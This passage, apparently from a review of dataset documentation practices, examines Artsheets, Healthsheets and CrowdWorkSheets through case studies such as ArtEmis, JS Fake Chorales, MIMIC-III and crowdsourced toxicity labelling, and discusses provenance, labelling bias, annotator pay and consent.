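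The answer on sacred and culturally sensitive objects addresses copyright instead of cultural sensitivity. It says that WikiArt shows copyrighted items under fair use, the American rule that allows some uses of a work without permission. But a ritual mask may be centuries old and free of copyright, and the community it came from may still forbid outsiders to look at it.

Srinivasan and colleagues found no information on the annotators' backgrounds, a serious omission in a dataset of personal reactions. Sixty-one per cent of the artworks drew both positive and negative emotions. Some of that variation must be individual taste, and some may come from where people grew up or what they believe, but someone using the dataset can't separate the two. Achlioptas and colleagues report that 6,788 annotators spent 11,138 hours on 454,684 responses, or about 67 responses each, at under a minute and a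 half per response. The Artsheet has lower figures, 6,377 annotators and 439,121 responses, possibly from an earlier draft of the paper.

Unlike most datasets, ArtEmis keeps each annotator's separate answer, along with an explanation in their own words of their reaction to the picture. Annotators who felt nothing, or who found the list of emotions too crude, could choose "something else" and say so. But they had no place to write that an hour of war scenes had been unpleasant or that the instructions were unclear.

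The gap still matters because researchers still use the data. *ProFocus* (2026) uses ArtEmis and its second version to test a program for explaining emotional responses. For the second version, annotators added 260,533 annotations to 52,933 of the original artworks to reduce emotional bias. It is difficult to judge how far this corrected the first group's bias without knowing who was in either group.

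### JS Fake Chorales: imitations of Bach

The other Artsheet describes 500 short pieces of four-part music composed by a program. For *JS Fake Chorales*, Peracha (2021) trained the program on 344 chorales by Johann Sebastian Bach, then played its pieces and the originals to listeners online and asked which were which. Listeners recognised 57 per cent of the program's pieces as artificial and 48 per cent of Bach's as genuine.

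Srinivasan and colleagues object that the dataset includes no non-Western or Indigenous music. This is an odd objection to a dataset that deliberately imitates one German composer, but it makes more sense as a comment on which music researchers keep choosing. They couldn't tell why Peracha had chosen Bach and guessed that the choice followed earlier research. An email to Peracha, whose address is in the Artsheet, might have settled the question. A revised version of Peracha's paper confirms their guess, saying that Bach's chorales were a good choice mainly because so many other studies use them, which makes comparison easy.

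The main text and appendix are inconsistent about the source of the chorales, which came from music21, a free toolkit for analysing music that includes a large library of scores. The main text says that individuals and institutions contributed this material, "the majority of which represent non-Western traditions". The appendix doesn't support this. It links to a list of contributors without counting them, and describes the resulting dataset as governed by modern Western traditions.

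The library's contents also suggest that the main text is wrong. music21's *User's Guide, Chapter 11* mentions Bach's complete chorales, string quartets by Haydn and Beethoven, madrigals by Monteverdi, and thousands of folk songs from the Essen collection and other databases. A search for Taiwan finds 27 entries. The Essen collection has a large Chinese part, but KernScores' *Data Collection Hightlights* counts more than twice as many German songs (5,365) as Chinese ones (2,246). Most likely, "non-Western" is a slip for "Western", since the passage goes on to call for more datasets centred on non-Western music. The wording doesn't affect the rest of the case study, because Peracha used only the Bach chorales.

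Two other faults are more instructive, because a dataset's own creator would probably have caught them. The Artsheet gives the length of every piece as two bars, then gives a median length of 11.375 bars in the next sentence. The two-bar limit belongs to the Bach Doodle Dataset, which Peracha describes for comparison. Under possible biases, the Artsheet lists only artist stereotyping and cultural appropriation. It defines appropriation as something a dominant culture does to a weaker one, which hardly applies to Bach. It omits a checkable bias that Peracha reports. Every generated piece is in 4/4 time, because the program did worse in other metres and listeners more often recognised its music as generated.

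The listeners are better documented than the ArtEmis annotators. They rated their own musical education on a six-point scale from none to a postgraduate degree specialising in Bach, and the Artsheet reproduces the scale. These ratings may not be reliable. Of the 6,810 responses Peracha received, 290 came from people who claimed the Bach degree. They recognised 49 per cent of the program's pieces, while people with no musical education recognised 59 per cent. The group is small, so the difference could be chance, but some people may have picked the most impressive option. An Artsheet can accurately report the qualifications annotators claimed and still mislead readers about their expertise.

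The Artsheet also omits the conditions for paying the Mechanical Turk workers. Peracha paid them only if they reached ten correct answers within 30 minutes, and they had to play each piece to the end. This was meant to discourage guessing, since each wrong answer used up time. But someone guessing at random needs about 20 pieces to get ten right, which takes less than eight minutes at the generated pieces' median length. Listeners as a whole were right 53 per cent of the time, so listening carefully would have saved a typical worker one or two pieces. A consumer who wants to use these judgements to measure musical quality ought to know this. An answer to the general datasheet's question about pay might have included it.

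### Who could answer the provenance questions

A computer scientist who has downloaded 80,000 pictures can't say who owned each painting in 1938. Srinivasan and colleagues accept this and want creators to consult art historians, curators, archivists, artists and lawyers, among others. They also think organisations may have to employ full-time ethics specialists, but they don't estimate the cost. Even at ten minutes per work, which is far too little to establish an ownership history, an art historian would need over 13,000 hours to cover ArtEmis, more than all the annotators together spent on the dataset.

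The team had the same trouble finding people. It involved art historians and consulted artists who work with generative software, but reports that it was unable to work directly with traditional artists or policy makers. The paper also doesn't mention asking any Indigenous group about the questions on Indigenous approval. The questions may be good, but Indigenous groups might have worded them differently, or asked for a right to refuse instead of a description of the process.

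Sometimes the person who could answer questions about a dataset has died. Margaret Greentree edited the collection of Bach chorales in the music21 toolkit and gave permission to distribute it. Michael Cuthbert, one of the toolkit's authors, thanks her in an MIT lecture and mentions her early death. A researcher who finds that a note in her edition differs from a printed score can now learn her reason only if she wrote it down.

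Living artists can document their own work, and at least one has. In *A Living Artist Published His Catalog Raisonné as an Open Dataset*, a New York painter announces a dataset of 3,000 to 4,000 of his works, listing the title, year, medium, dimensions and collection of each. He allows research and other non-commercial use. He can answer nearly every provenance question himself, including what he consents to. Artists who have died can't do this, nor can the many who have neither the time nor the records.

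### Use since 2021, and the lawsuits over image generators

Few dataset creators seem to have used the Artsheet. The clearest case is ArtBench-10, a 2022 dataset of 60,000 images in ten styles for training and testing image generators. Its four creators answered the Artsheet questions in an appendix. Heritage specialists can also choose the datasheet for digital heritage collections that Henk Alkemade and colleagues published in 2023. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) cites that datasheet.

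Some of the ArtBench-10 answers are informative. Each image has a tag saying whether it is in the public domain, a record for individual works that the form doesn't require. The creators also admit a heavy bias towards European, modern North American and East Asian art. For the labels, they name the curators of two of their three sources, a researcher on Japanese prints and a Scottish writer on alchemy, but they have no information about the annotators for the third, WikiArt. The form asks whether they consulted artists, museums or Indigenous groups, and they reply that only they were involved, so the question made the omission public but did not lead them to consult anyone.

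Their answer on licensing is the weakest. They write that they release the data under a "Fair Use license", but no such licence exists. Fair use is a defence, and a court decides after the event whether it applies. WikiArt's grounds for claiming it include educational purpose and low-resolution copies. Those grounds support showing a painting in an online encyclopedia, but they may not cover training a program that generates new pictures in the same style. One copy of the WikiArt data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, permits only non-commercial research.

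Artists and picture agencies have been suing the makers of image generators over this kind of training since 2023. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs. During the trial it dropped the claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and in November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim. Whether music is free to use can also depend on the country. The maintainers of music21 say that they don't own most of the scores in their library, and that to the best of their knowledge the music is free to use in the United States, though perhaps not everywhere.

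The Artsheet is only partly suited to such disputes. Its question about licences for the source works is the right one, but the case study on the Bach imitations words it as a question about licences for "the content" and answers it for the generated pieces. The case study doesn't state whether Greentree's permission to distribute her edition also covered training a program on it. The consent question is about people the data describe, with Indigenous groups as the example, so a dataset creator could skip it for a living painter whose pictures are in the dataset. The Artsheet also has no question about the country where anyone copied the works or trained a model on them.

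## Healthsheet: documentation for health datasets

*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the datasheet to health data such as hospital records, which reflect choices people made before anyone thought of building a dataset. Doctors decided which tests to order, and people who couldn't reach the hospital left no record. The paper also gives a legal reason for the adaptation. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, doesn't require an ethics review before someone collects or reuses health data, and it doesn't restrict data once the identifying details have been removed.

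### The first draft and the interviews

The ten-person team, all at Google Research, reviewed the literature on machine learning for health and drafted a first adaptation, the Primary Healthsheet. They then went through the draft with 21 experts in interviews that lasted between 30 minutes and three hours each. Seven of the experts had clinical backgrounds, six did research on machine learning for health and four worked on products. The others included specialists in law, privacy and bioethics. Earlier interviewees referred some of the experts, and this way of recruiting tends to find people who already know and agree with each other.

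Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consult patients, and they think patients could greatly improve the questions. The omission is awkward because the form covers whether patients agreed to have their ethnicity recorded and whether people with disabilities could take part.

The interviewees complained most often about missing or scattered background information, labelling, and the criteria for including patients. After revising the questions, the team tried them on three public datasets. MIMIC-III holds intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, MSOAC holds data from multiple sclerosis clinical trials, and Floodlight holds the results of smartphone tests taken by people with the disease.

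### Versions, patients and machines

Health datasets often grow over many years. MIMIC-II covers 2001 to 2008, MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019. A developer who trained a program on MIMIC-III and tested it on MIMIC-IV could therefore be testing it on hospital stays that were also in the training data. To prevent such mistakes, creators state which version the Healthsheet describes, what changed and why, and whether the new version has new patients or only more data on the old ones.

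The form also covers sub-versions, which arise from smaller changes. Many health datasets come without labels or a set task, and outside researchers add these later. MIMIC-Extract, for example, is a widely used sub-version of MIMIC-III. Rostamzadeh and colleagues don't expect the original creators to track everything that others derive from their data, but hope the community will document the popular sub-versions. That is optimistic, given how few creators document even their own datasets. For a dataset like Floodlight, which continually adds new results, creators report how often they update it. They should revise the Healthsheet too, as programmers do with software documentation.

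One patient in a health dataset may have several hospital admissions, each with several scans. Healthsheet asks creators to report the number of patients as well as the number of records, and to say whether certain records should be kept together when the data are divided for training and testing. If a patient's ten X-rays are split between the training and test sets, the program can do well in the test by recognising the patient.

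The questions on inclusion cover who could enter the dataset. Creators describe the recruitment strategy, the criteria for taking part, the languages in which staff or an app communicated with patients, and any provision for disability. Some people with multiple sclerosis have a tremor or poor eyesight and may be unable to complete a test on a phone. A dataset of completed tests would then make the disease look milder than it is. The standard scale for disability in multiple sclerosis was also developed on a narrow group, men whom the United States Army had hospitalised during the Second World War.

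One interviewee said they could tell from a neonatal unit's name which babies its X-rays would show, but that most people couldn't. Another thought that data from American hospitals might suit a British or Canadian hospital, perhaps a South African one, and probably not an Eritrean one. People using a dataset can make these judgements only if its creator names the places the data came from and describes how patients got there.

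Creators explain why they recorded demographic categories and who assigned them. A patient may have chosen an ethnicity from a list, or a staff member may have guessed it. If staff guessed, a check of whether a program works equally well for all groups partly measures how patients looked to staff. Creators also say whether patients knew about and agreed to this use of their data, and whether patients can correct an entry, for example after changing gender. If the dataset has no demographic data, creators say whether a law prevented them from collecting it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call for particular care with race. Researchers need data on race to find unequal treatment, but they may mistake the effects of poor housing or poor care for biological differences.

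The device questions cover details such as the model of an MRI scanner or phone. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why a dataset consumer might need them. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger, overestimate the blood oxygen of people with darker skin, so two patients with the same reading can have different oxygen levels.

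Creators also list confounding factors, which are differences in how the data were produced that a program could treat as signs of disease. If a hospital scanned healthy volunteers on one machine and patients on another, a program could tell the groups apart by differences between the machines, then fail on scans from a third machine. The general datasheet's question about errors might not reveal this problem, because each scan could be free of errors.

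### How a label can exclude patients

According to one interviewee, working out how someone generated the labels is often the hardest part of using a health dataset. Another took heart attacks as an example and asked whether the definition relied on a blood test or on symptoms, adding that such choices exclude women and ethnic minorities. (The paper attributes this remark to participant 2 in one place and participant 4 in another.)

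A team could exclude some patients by labeling a hospital stay as a heart attack only if the notes mention chest pain. A woman who had a heart attack but arrived breathless and nauseous, without chest pain, would then count as a patient who didn't have one. A program trained on these labels would learn to associate her symptoms with other conditions, and as with the tweet filter, the mistake wouldn't show up in its test score. A definition based on a blood test would include her only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors often decide that from the symptoms.

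In a Healthsheet, dataset creators report what kind of label they used. A gold-standard label comes from the most trusted evidence available, such as a biopsy that confirms cancer. A proxy label stands in for something the records don't state directly. For example, a researcher might compute from a patient's records whether they had an acute kidney injury. Because that condition has several definitions, the creator names the one used, along with the tables and fields in the calculation. Creators also report what share of the data has gold-standard labels. They could usefully add which patients lack them, because doctors mostly biopsy people they already suspect of having cancer.

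A poor proxy can harm patients. Alderman and colleagues describe a program, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, for deciding which patients should get extra care. Its developers used past spending on a patient as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Hospitals had spent too little on Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Even if the spending figures were accurate, it was a mistake to treat them as a measure of need, and someone using the dataset could spot that mistake from a one-line description of the label.

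When people assign the labels, creators answer a much longer list of questions:

- How many people labelled the data, and how many labelled each item?
- Where do they live and come from, what are their age, gender, race and ethnicity, and how many years of experience do they have?
- What guidelines did they follow?
- How far did they agree, and how did the creators deal with disagreement?
- Does the dataset include every label, or only a summary such as the majority vote?
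- How long did an average item take?
- Did the labellers get paid, and if so by whom, how much, and by the hour or by the case?

Healthsheet's labelling questions are a clear improvement on the general datasheet's three. The answers about time and pay are especially informative together. If a radiologist earned a fixed sum per X-ray and spent 15 seconds on each, someone using the dataset has good reason to look at some of the X-rays again.

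Interviewees noted that doctors often disagree, but even a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that assessments of pain tend to underrate what Black patients feel. Three doctors who share that tendency will agree with one another and all be wrong. The form has a question about subjective sources of inconsistency, such as several people reading a scale differently, but this wouldn't necessarily reveal an error that everyone makes.

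The questions about labellers' backgrounds may also be hard to answer, because averages that would protect the privacy of a thousand crowdworkers don't protect that of three eye specialists at a named hospital. As in the general datasheet, the dataset's creator answers on the labellers' behalf. Clinicians who label data for a colleague are probably freer to complain than Mechanical Turk workers, but their complaints may still not reach the dataset's consumers.

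A more recent medical dataset comes closer to letting readers see how it was labelled. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether programs can detect false statements in answers to medical questions. It describes how both the first annotators and the adjudicators who reviewed the cases were recruited, and breaks down the results by the annotators' background. The instructions for each group and the individual decisions are published, in one format for people and another for software. Someone who doubts a label can look up who decided what and under which instructions, instead of relying on a summary figure for agreement.

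### The dispute over the research team's own demographics

The Primary Healthsheet included a question about demographic disparity in the team that made the dataset. The reasoning was that researchers' backgrounds influence which diseases get studied. For example, cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people, gets far more research money than sickle cell disease, another genetic disorder of similar severity that mainly affects Black people.

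Most interviewees wanted to keep the question about the team's diversity. Four thought the questions about patients' demographics, labelling guidelines and the researchers' expertise mattered more, and two of these four wanted to remove or change the diversity question. One objector accepted that sickle cell disease was badly underfunded but said the question wouldn't help anyone interpret a dataset, because a cystic fibrosis dataset is still a cystic fibrosis dataset whoever made it. Another interviewee found the wording too subjective, since ten white men of similar age from one university might sincerely consider their team diverse by the standards of their field.

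In favour of keeping it, one interviewee who creates datasets described a review of health projects from 2019 that used machine learning. Teams working with public datasets were more diverse, while private datasets tended to stay with older white male professors. This is a good argument for releasing data, but it concerns who uses a dataset and doesn't show that a more diverse team builds a better one. To that extent, the objection about interpretation seems stronger. Still, a funder could learn something from the answers in a hundred Healthsheets that a consumer couldn't learn from one.

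The team settled on two questions, one about the demographics of the people who made the dataset and one about their backgrounds and expertise. Only the second is in the template at the end of the paper, and the paper doesn't explain why the first is missing. The question about expertise had drawn little opposition. As one interviewee said, a team that collects pictures of skin conditions ought to include clinicians.

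### What the three trials could not find

Rostamzadeh and colleagues had not made any of the three datasets, so they searched official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles for answers. They could only assume from Floodlight's website that the drug company Roche had paid for it. Only MIMIC-III came with ready-made statistics. They had the most trouble finding out how each piece of data had been acquired, and even for MIMIC-III they couldn't establish this for some fields. They often couldn't tell who had curated the data.

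The paper includes the completed Healthsheet for MIMIC-III, in which more than a dozen answers are wholly or partly "could not find". For example, the team couldn't find out who had assigned the demographic categories of the 46,520 patients, or whether the hospital had catered for patients who spoke other languages. They did find that nobody had asked the patients for consent, a requirement that was waived because the research didn't affect their care and the records no longer identified them.

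One answer about MIMIC-III contains a mistake that the dataset's creators would probably have noticed. The question is whether any records were left out during preprocessing, but the answer gives the selection rules of a study that used MIMIC-IV. That study selected patients who had had a breathing tube removed and excluded those under 18. The versioning questions are meant to prevent this kind of mix-up, which could lead a reader to conclude that MIMIC-III contains no children and only patients coming off ventilators.

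In the MIMIC-III example, the labelling section is blank because the dataset has no labels of its own. The paper therefore has no worked example for the labelling questions, which are its most detailed.

Outsiders are even less able to document motives. They can read a stated purpose on a website, but only the people who made the dataset know why they chose one disease or hospital over another. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose that a dataset's owners officially confirm the contents of its Healthsheet. That would have caught the mistake about MIMIC-IV, provided the owners read the Healthsheet carefully.

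### Reasons to write one, and reasons not to

All 21 interviewees said they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them. That is encouraging, but easy to say, especially to the people who designed the form. Several were much less hopeful about who would write them. One said researchers get no proper credit for documentation. Another thought it fair to expect a detailed document from someone releasing a dataset, as long as writing it wasn't the most time-consuming part of the project.

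The best practical argument for documentation was that it saves time later. One interviewee reported getting about ten emails a day from people asking where to find something in a dataset. But an interviewee also imagined a creator who would prefer to "bury" something odd about their data. A shorter form or better software would not persuade such a creator to disclose it.

Others suggested outside pressure from repositories, which could refuse data that came without a standard document, or from universities, which could count shared datasets when deciding on promotions. Counting datasets would reward researchers for releasing data, but not necessarily for describing them well. To reward good documentation, a promotion committee would have to assess it, and may not have the time or knowledge to do so.

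### STANDING Together and the patients' part in it

STANDING Together, a larger international programme that involved patients, has since covered much of the same material as Healthsheet. It ran from December 2021 to November 2023. Alderman and colleagues set out its 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document health datasets and 11 for people who use them. Alderman's co-authors include two members of the Healthsheet team, Negar Rostamzadeh and Katherine Heller, and many of the documentation items developed from the Healthsheet and the general datasheet.

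Two patients were co-investigators. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public met every three months and advised on content and wording, drawing on their own experience of unequal health care. Three of them also took part in the final meeting. Because *Tackling algorithmic bias* is a consensus document, it is hard to tell which recommendations they changed, but one is clearly about people in their position. Under that recommendation, dataset creators describe what part patients and the public played and say whether they shared the data or findings with the people represented. Sharing the data can let people check whether the dataset describes them as they would describe themselves. The Healthsheet's question about correcting demographic entries is narrower.

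The programme used the Delphi method, in which participants vote and comment on proposals over several rounds while the organisers revise the wording. The three online rounds had 194, 106 and 71 participants, and the third covered only a single late proposal. On average, about 16 per cent of participants were members of the public. An item was dropped online only if at least 75 per cent voted to exclude it, and none was. The authors concede that tired respondents may have accepted most items without much thought. The two-day meeting in June 2023 had a stricter rule, under which an item needed 70 per cent of the votes to stay in. The 26 participants there removed three items and added one.

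*Data Fit for Health Equity* overstates the vote when it says that the four rounds involved more than 350 people from 58 countries. Alderman and colleagues count 194 Delphi participants from 25 countries, and their larger figures include interviews and advisory groups. The 58 countries also include those of people who only looked at the drafts on the project's website. The vote still had a much broader base than 21 interviews.

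Unlike the Healthsheet, the recommendations call for creators to explain who chose and named the labels, identify those with a high risk of bias, and describe any attempt to reduce it. For the heart-attack dataset, creators would have to name whoever chose the definition and say which patients it might miss. The recommendation on labels doesn't cover how many people labelled the data, how long they took or what they earned. Alderman and colleagues advise creators to use a Healthsheet or datasheet as well, and don't prescribe a layout for the document.

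Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, measured how well five existing forms cover the recommendations. They split the recommendations into 51 pieces of information and found 29 in the Healthsheet, more than in any other form. Thirteen were in none of the five, including competing interests and bias that arises during labelling. These counts depend on judgement, since the Healthsheet's question about inconsistent labellers arguably partly covers labelling bias. A creator who answers all 83 of the Healthsheet's questions will still need to add information to meet the recommendations.

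### Healthsheets in use

Very few dataset creators have written a Healthsheet. Heinke and colleagues searched papers and the code-sharing site GitHub and found documentation for 254 datasets, but only two Healthsheets. Among the health datasets they found, 11 had a general datasheet. Their search ended in September 2024 and didn't cover internal company documents, so more Healthsheets may exist. The creators of a newer eye-disease dataset from the 27 sites of Moorfields Eye Hospital drew on STANDING Together and the general datasheet instead, according to *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*.

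Heinke and colleagues also surveyed 29 people who create or use health data. Everyone who assessed the Healthsheet as a user of data found it useful, though no form had more than 11 such assessments. Some thought it lacked thorough reporting on ethical approval and consent. The template has questions on both, so they may have wanted more detail or missed the questions in such a long form.

The survey's organisers have done this work themselves, as part of the team behind AI-READI, a diabetes dataset funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Their Healthsheet took more than 15 people over two months. That is far longer than Bender and Friedman's estimate for a data statement, but AI-READI is much more complicated than a collection of tweets. Its third version has more than 350,000 files from 2,280 participants, including eye scans, heart recordings and glucose readings (FAIR Data Innovations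 Hub, *Version 3 of the AI-READI Dataset is Released*, 2025).

Unlike MIMIC-III, AI-READI was planned for machine learning from the start, so its creators could decide whom to include before they collected any data. According to the University of Washington's *Flagship AI-ready dataset released in type 2 diabetes study*, recruiters in Seattle, San Diego and Birmingham, Alabama, were to enrol 4,000 people, half of them women. Participants would be split equally among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and equally among four stages, from no diabetes to treatment with insulin.

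Consumers can't check all of this for themselves. The public edition of the second version, which Bridge2AI's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* describes, leaves out sex, ethnicity and medication. In combination, such details could identify someone, which is a good reason to withhold them. In these cases Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing totals for each group. From the totals, a developer can learn how many Black women took part, but not whether a program trained on the public files works as well for them as for everyone else.

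## CrowdWorkSheets: documentation of crowdsourced labelling

The Healthsheet's labelling questions suit labelling by a few clinicians, whom the dataset creator may know personally. Crowdworkers are usually strangers to the creator, and a single dataset can involve thousands of them. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) offers 25 questions about crowdsourced labelling, which a creator can answer alongside a general datasheet. Five of its seven authors had already made much of its argument in *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), which gave dataset creators a list of recommendations. *CrowdWorkSheets* turns these into questions and adds some subjects, such as whether annotators can withdraw their labels.

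### Annotators are not interchangeable

Crowdwork platforms treat annotators as interchangeable, so anyone with a high enough approval rate can do the next task. Díaz and colleagues object that a label often depends on the annotator's knowledge and life experience. Part of their evidence is Zeerak Waseem's research on hate speech, in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with ordinary crowdworkers.

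A study in Chicago shows where such disagreements can come from. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) describes work towards a program that would detect aggression, loss and substance use in posts by young people with links to gangs. Two African American Chicagoans, recommended by a local violence-prevention organisation, labelled 1,851 tweets that contained images. Two social work students labelled the same tweets after learning about local rivalries, observing 20 users' accounts for a week and practising on 100 posts. The researchers gave the two Chicagoans no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn how the Chicagoans defined it.

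The students saw aggression in 2.9 and 4.8 per cent of the tweets, while the Chicagoans saw it in 13.4 and 20.3 per cent. The two groups mostly agreed on loss and substance use. Many of their disagreements about aggression involved hand gestures. The Chicagoans could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Gestures made no significant difference to whether either student saw aggression, so Patton and colleagues conclude that hiring more annotators without local knowledge probably wouldn't have revealed what the gestures meant.

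The Chicagoans weren't necessarily always right. They finished the dataset in about two days and admitted to choosing some labels by mistake. They may also have leaned towards labelling posts as aggressive, because missing a threat could get someone they know killed. One of the students was also African American, so a table of the annotators' races would not have shown the difference in local knowledge that mattered.

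Annotators' knowledge of a subject can also lead them to label text incorrectly. In a study that Díaz and colleagues cite, annotators judged whether a text stated a particular medical relationship. Medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say yes when the text didn't state it, because they already knew the relationship was real.

Comparisons of broad demographic groups tend to find smaller differences than the one in Chicago. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, including Díaz, had 637 people rate how harmful they found 1,000 computer-generated images and the prompts behind them. The raters came in similar numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the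 youngest compared with the oldest, which is statistically significant but negligible. The team had favoured images that divided earlier raters, so ordinary images might produce smaller gaps.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) gives more reason for caution about demographics. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, allowing for differences between individual annotators and between texts. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic predicted the labels by itself, though combinations sometimes did. In a hate-speech dataset, for example, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Maurer and colleagues also split another dataset's annotators into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, so two groups of annotators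 can look the same in a demographic table and still label differently.

Other results are mixed. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that ethnicity and gender consistently help explain polarised toxicity ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 per cent of the variation in sexism labels to the tweets, leaving 8 per cent for demographics and error combined. Both findings can hold if most tweets are clearly sexist or clearly not, and annotators' backgrounds matter for the doubtful ones. The direction of the effect also varies. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

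### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that one in five annotators in a large pool speaks a certain dialect. A tweet contains a word that is a friendly greeting in the dialect and an insult elsewhere. Every dialect speaker would label the tweet harmless, and everyone else would label it toxic. The requester shows it to five annotators at random and keeps the majority's answer. The dialect speakers win only if they make up at least three of the five, and the probability of that is

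10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Dialect speakers are 20 per cent of the pool, but their reading wins the vote on only about 6 per cent of such tweets. Raising the number of annotators to 15 per tweet lowers their chance to about 0.4 per cent, because they then need eight votes. A larger sample reflects the pool's majority more reliably, but the majority misunderstands what the writer meant by this word.

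Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, looked for this effect in real data. They compared each annotator's answers with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3, while the majority label for "joy" represented most annotators about equally well. In a separate dataset on positive and negative sentiment, the majority label represented White annotators slightly better than Black annotators, with average scores of 0.42 and 0.37. That gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and a low score can also be a sign of carelessness.

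Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail at which creators release labels: only the merged label, the distribution of answers, each annotator's answers, or those answers with background information about the annotators. In the dialect example, the separate answers would show that the same people disagreed about every tweet with this word, and the background information could show that those people speak the dialect.

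### The 25 questions and 20,000 invented tweets

Díaz and colleagues illustrate their questions with a hypothetical dataset for academic research on content moderation, in which annotators rate 20,000 English-language tweets on a four-point toxicity scale. The sample answers are meant to provoke discussion rather than serve as a model to copy.

The first five questions concern the task. Creators describe its subjective aspects and their assumptions about annotators. They explain how they chose the wording of the instructions and checked that it was clear. They also provide the exact text, which the general datasheet doesn't require. Finally, they describe any risks to annotators and say whether annotators knew about them beforehand. In the tweet example, each member of the research team tries the task on 50 items. The team then runs small pilots with different wordings and keeps the one that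 causes the least confusion. It warns annotators about slurs and hate speech, and tells them it expects people to disagree.

Six questions cover the selection of annotators:

- Which perspectives should have priority, and how did the creators find them?
- Which would be harmful to include, and how did the creators screen them out?
- Did they use demographics to select annotators?
- What summary statistics do they have on the annotators?
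- Might annotators' backgrounds have affected the labels?
- Do the annotators include members of the communities that a system trained on the data could affect?

The hypothetical team looks for people who have experienced online harassment. It also aims for a rough gender balance and wants at least 10 per cent of annotators to be over 65.

The next five questions are about the platform. Creators name it, explain why they chose it and say whether it could supply the annotators they needed. They also describe how annotators could communicate with them and what effect this had, then report the pay and any standard used to set it. In the example, the team pays $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets that should take no more than 15 minutes, or at least $25 an hour. If five people rated each tweet, the total would be about $15,600 before platform fees and quality checks, but the actual total can't be calculated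 because the example omits the number of raters per tweet. None of the 25 questions covers this number, although the Healthsheet has a question about it.

Dataset creators answer four questions on analysis: how they defined and checked quality, whether they found patterns of disagreement, whether they looked for the causes, and how individual answers relate to the released labels. Agreement among the hypothetical annotators is low, with a kappa of 0.25. The team found demographic groups whose members agreed with one another but not with the majority, so it doesn't attribute the low agreement to carelessness. It therefore releases all the individual answers and no merged label, which is sensible for this task.

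The last five questions cover release and maintenance. Creators say whether the labels may become outdated, which changes in conditions or definitions would make them less useful, and whether they will track or restrict use of the data. They also say whether annotators know how the data will be released, will hear about changes, and can withdraw their answers. The team records when annotators made each rating and reviews every application to use the data. Annotators can join a mailing list for news but can't withdraw their ratings.

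### Disagreement as a reason for exclusion

The team wants to exclude annotators who belong to hateful online communities, so it picks several tweets that its members consider unambiguously toxic and rejects anyone who doesn't label them toxic. This is hard to reconcile with telling annotators that the task is subjective. The screen measures agreement with the researchers, so a member of a hateful community could pass by knowing which tweets other people find toxic. Someone from a minority who recognises a slur as banter between friends could fail, even though the team set out to include people like that.

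The quality checks have the same weakness. Each batch includes five test questions. One checks attention, two repeat earlier items to see whether the annotator answers consistently, and two are tweets that the team has already rated. The team discards any batch with two or more wrong answers, so an annotator who reads carefully and answers consistently still loses the whole batch if they disagree with the team about both rated tweets. Discarded batches make up 12 per cent of the data.

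The example doesn't say whether annotators were paid for discarded batches. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers reported having work rejected or going unpaid, yet none of the CrowdWorkSheets questions is about rejection. A dataset creator could report an excellent hourly rate without mentioning that some annotators earned nothing.

Some checks are necessary, since people who click at random can earn money faster than people who read. But the first three test questions can catch random clicking without testing anyone's opinions. If a creator also uses tweets with expected answers, the documentation should include those tweets and report how many annotators the creator excluded solely because of their answers to them.

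### Labels that annotators can't withdraw

The team says it can't remove an annotator's ratings because, by design, it has no way of linking a person to specific answers. In an earlier answer, it likewise describes steps to keep ratings separate from demographic information. That separation contradicts another answer, in which the team says it releases every rating with the demographics of the person who gave it, grouped so that no one is uniquely identifiable. The platform must also have known, at least for a while, who completed each batch in order to pay them.

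Destroying the link to a person's identity makes sense because a leak then can't expose anyone. A random code could preserve most of this protection and still allow withdrawal. The platform would give each annotator a code, and the team would store it with the ratings without learning the person's name. An annotator who later sent in the code could have their ratings removed from the next version. Older copies would still exist, but the team reviews everyone who uses the dataset and has their contact details, so it could ask them to switch to the new version.

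Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, say that people should at minimum have a simple and accessible way to revoke consent. They were writing about people in photographs, and a toxicity rating usually reveals less than a face does. But these annotators were chosen because they had experienced harassment, and their ratings may show what still upsets them.

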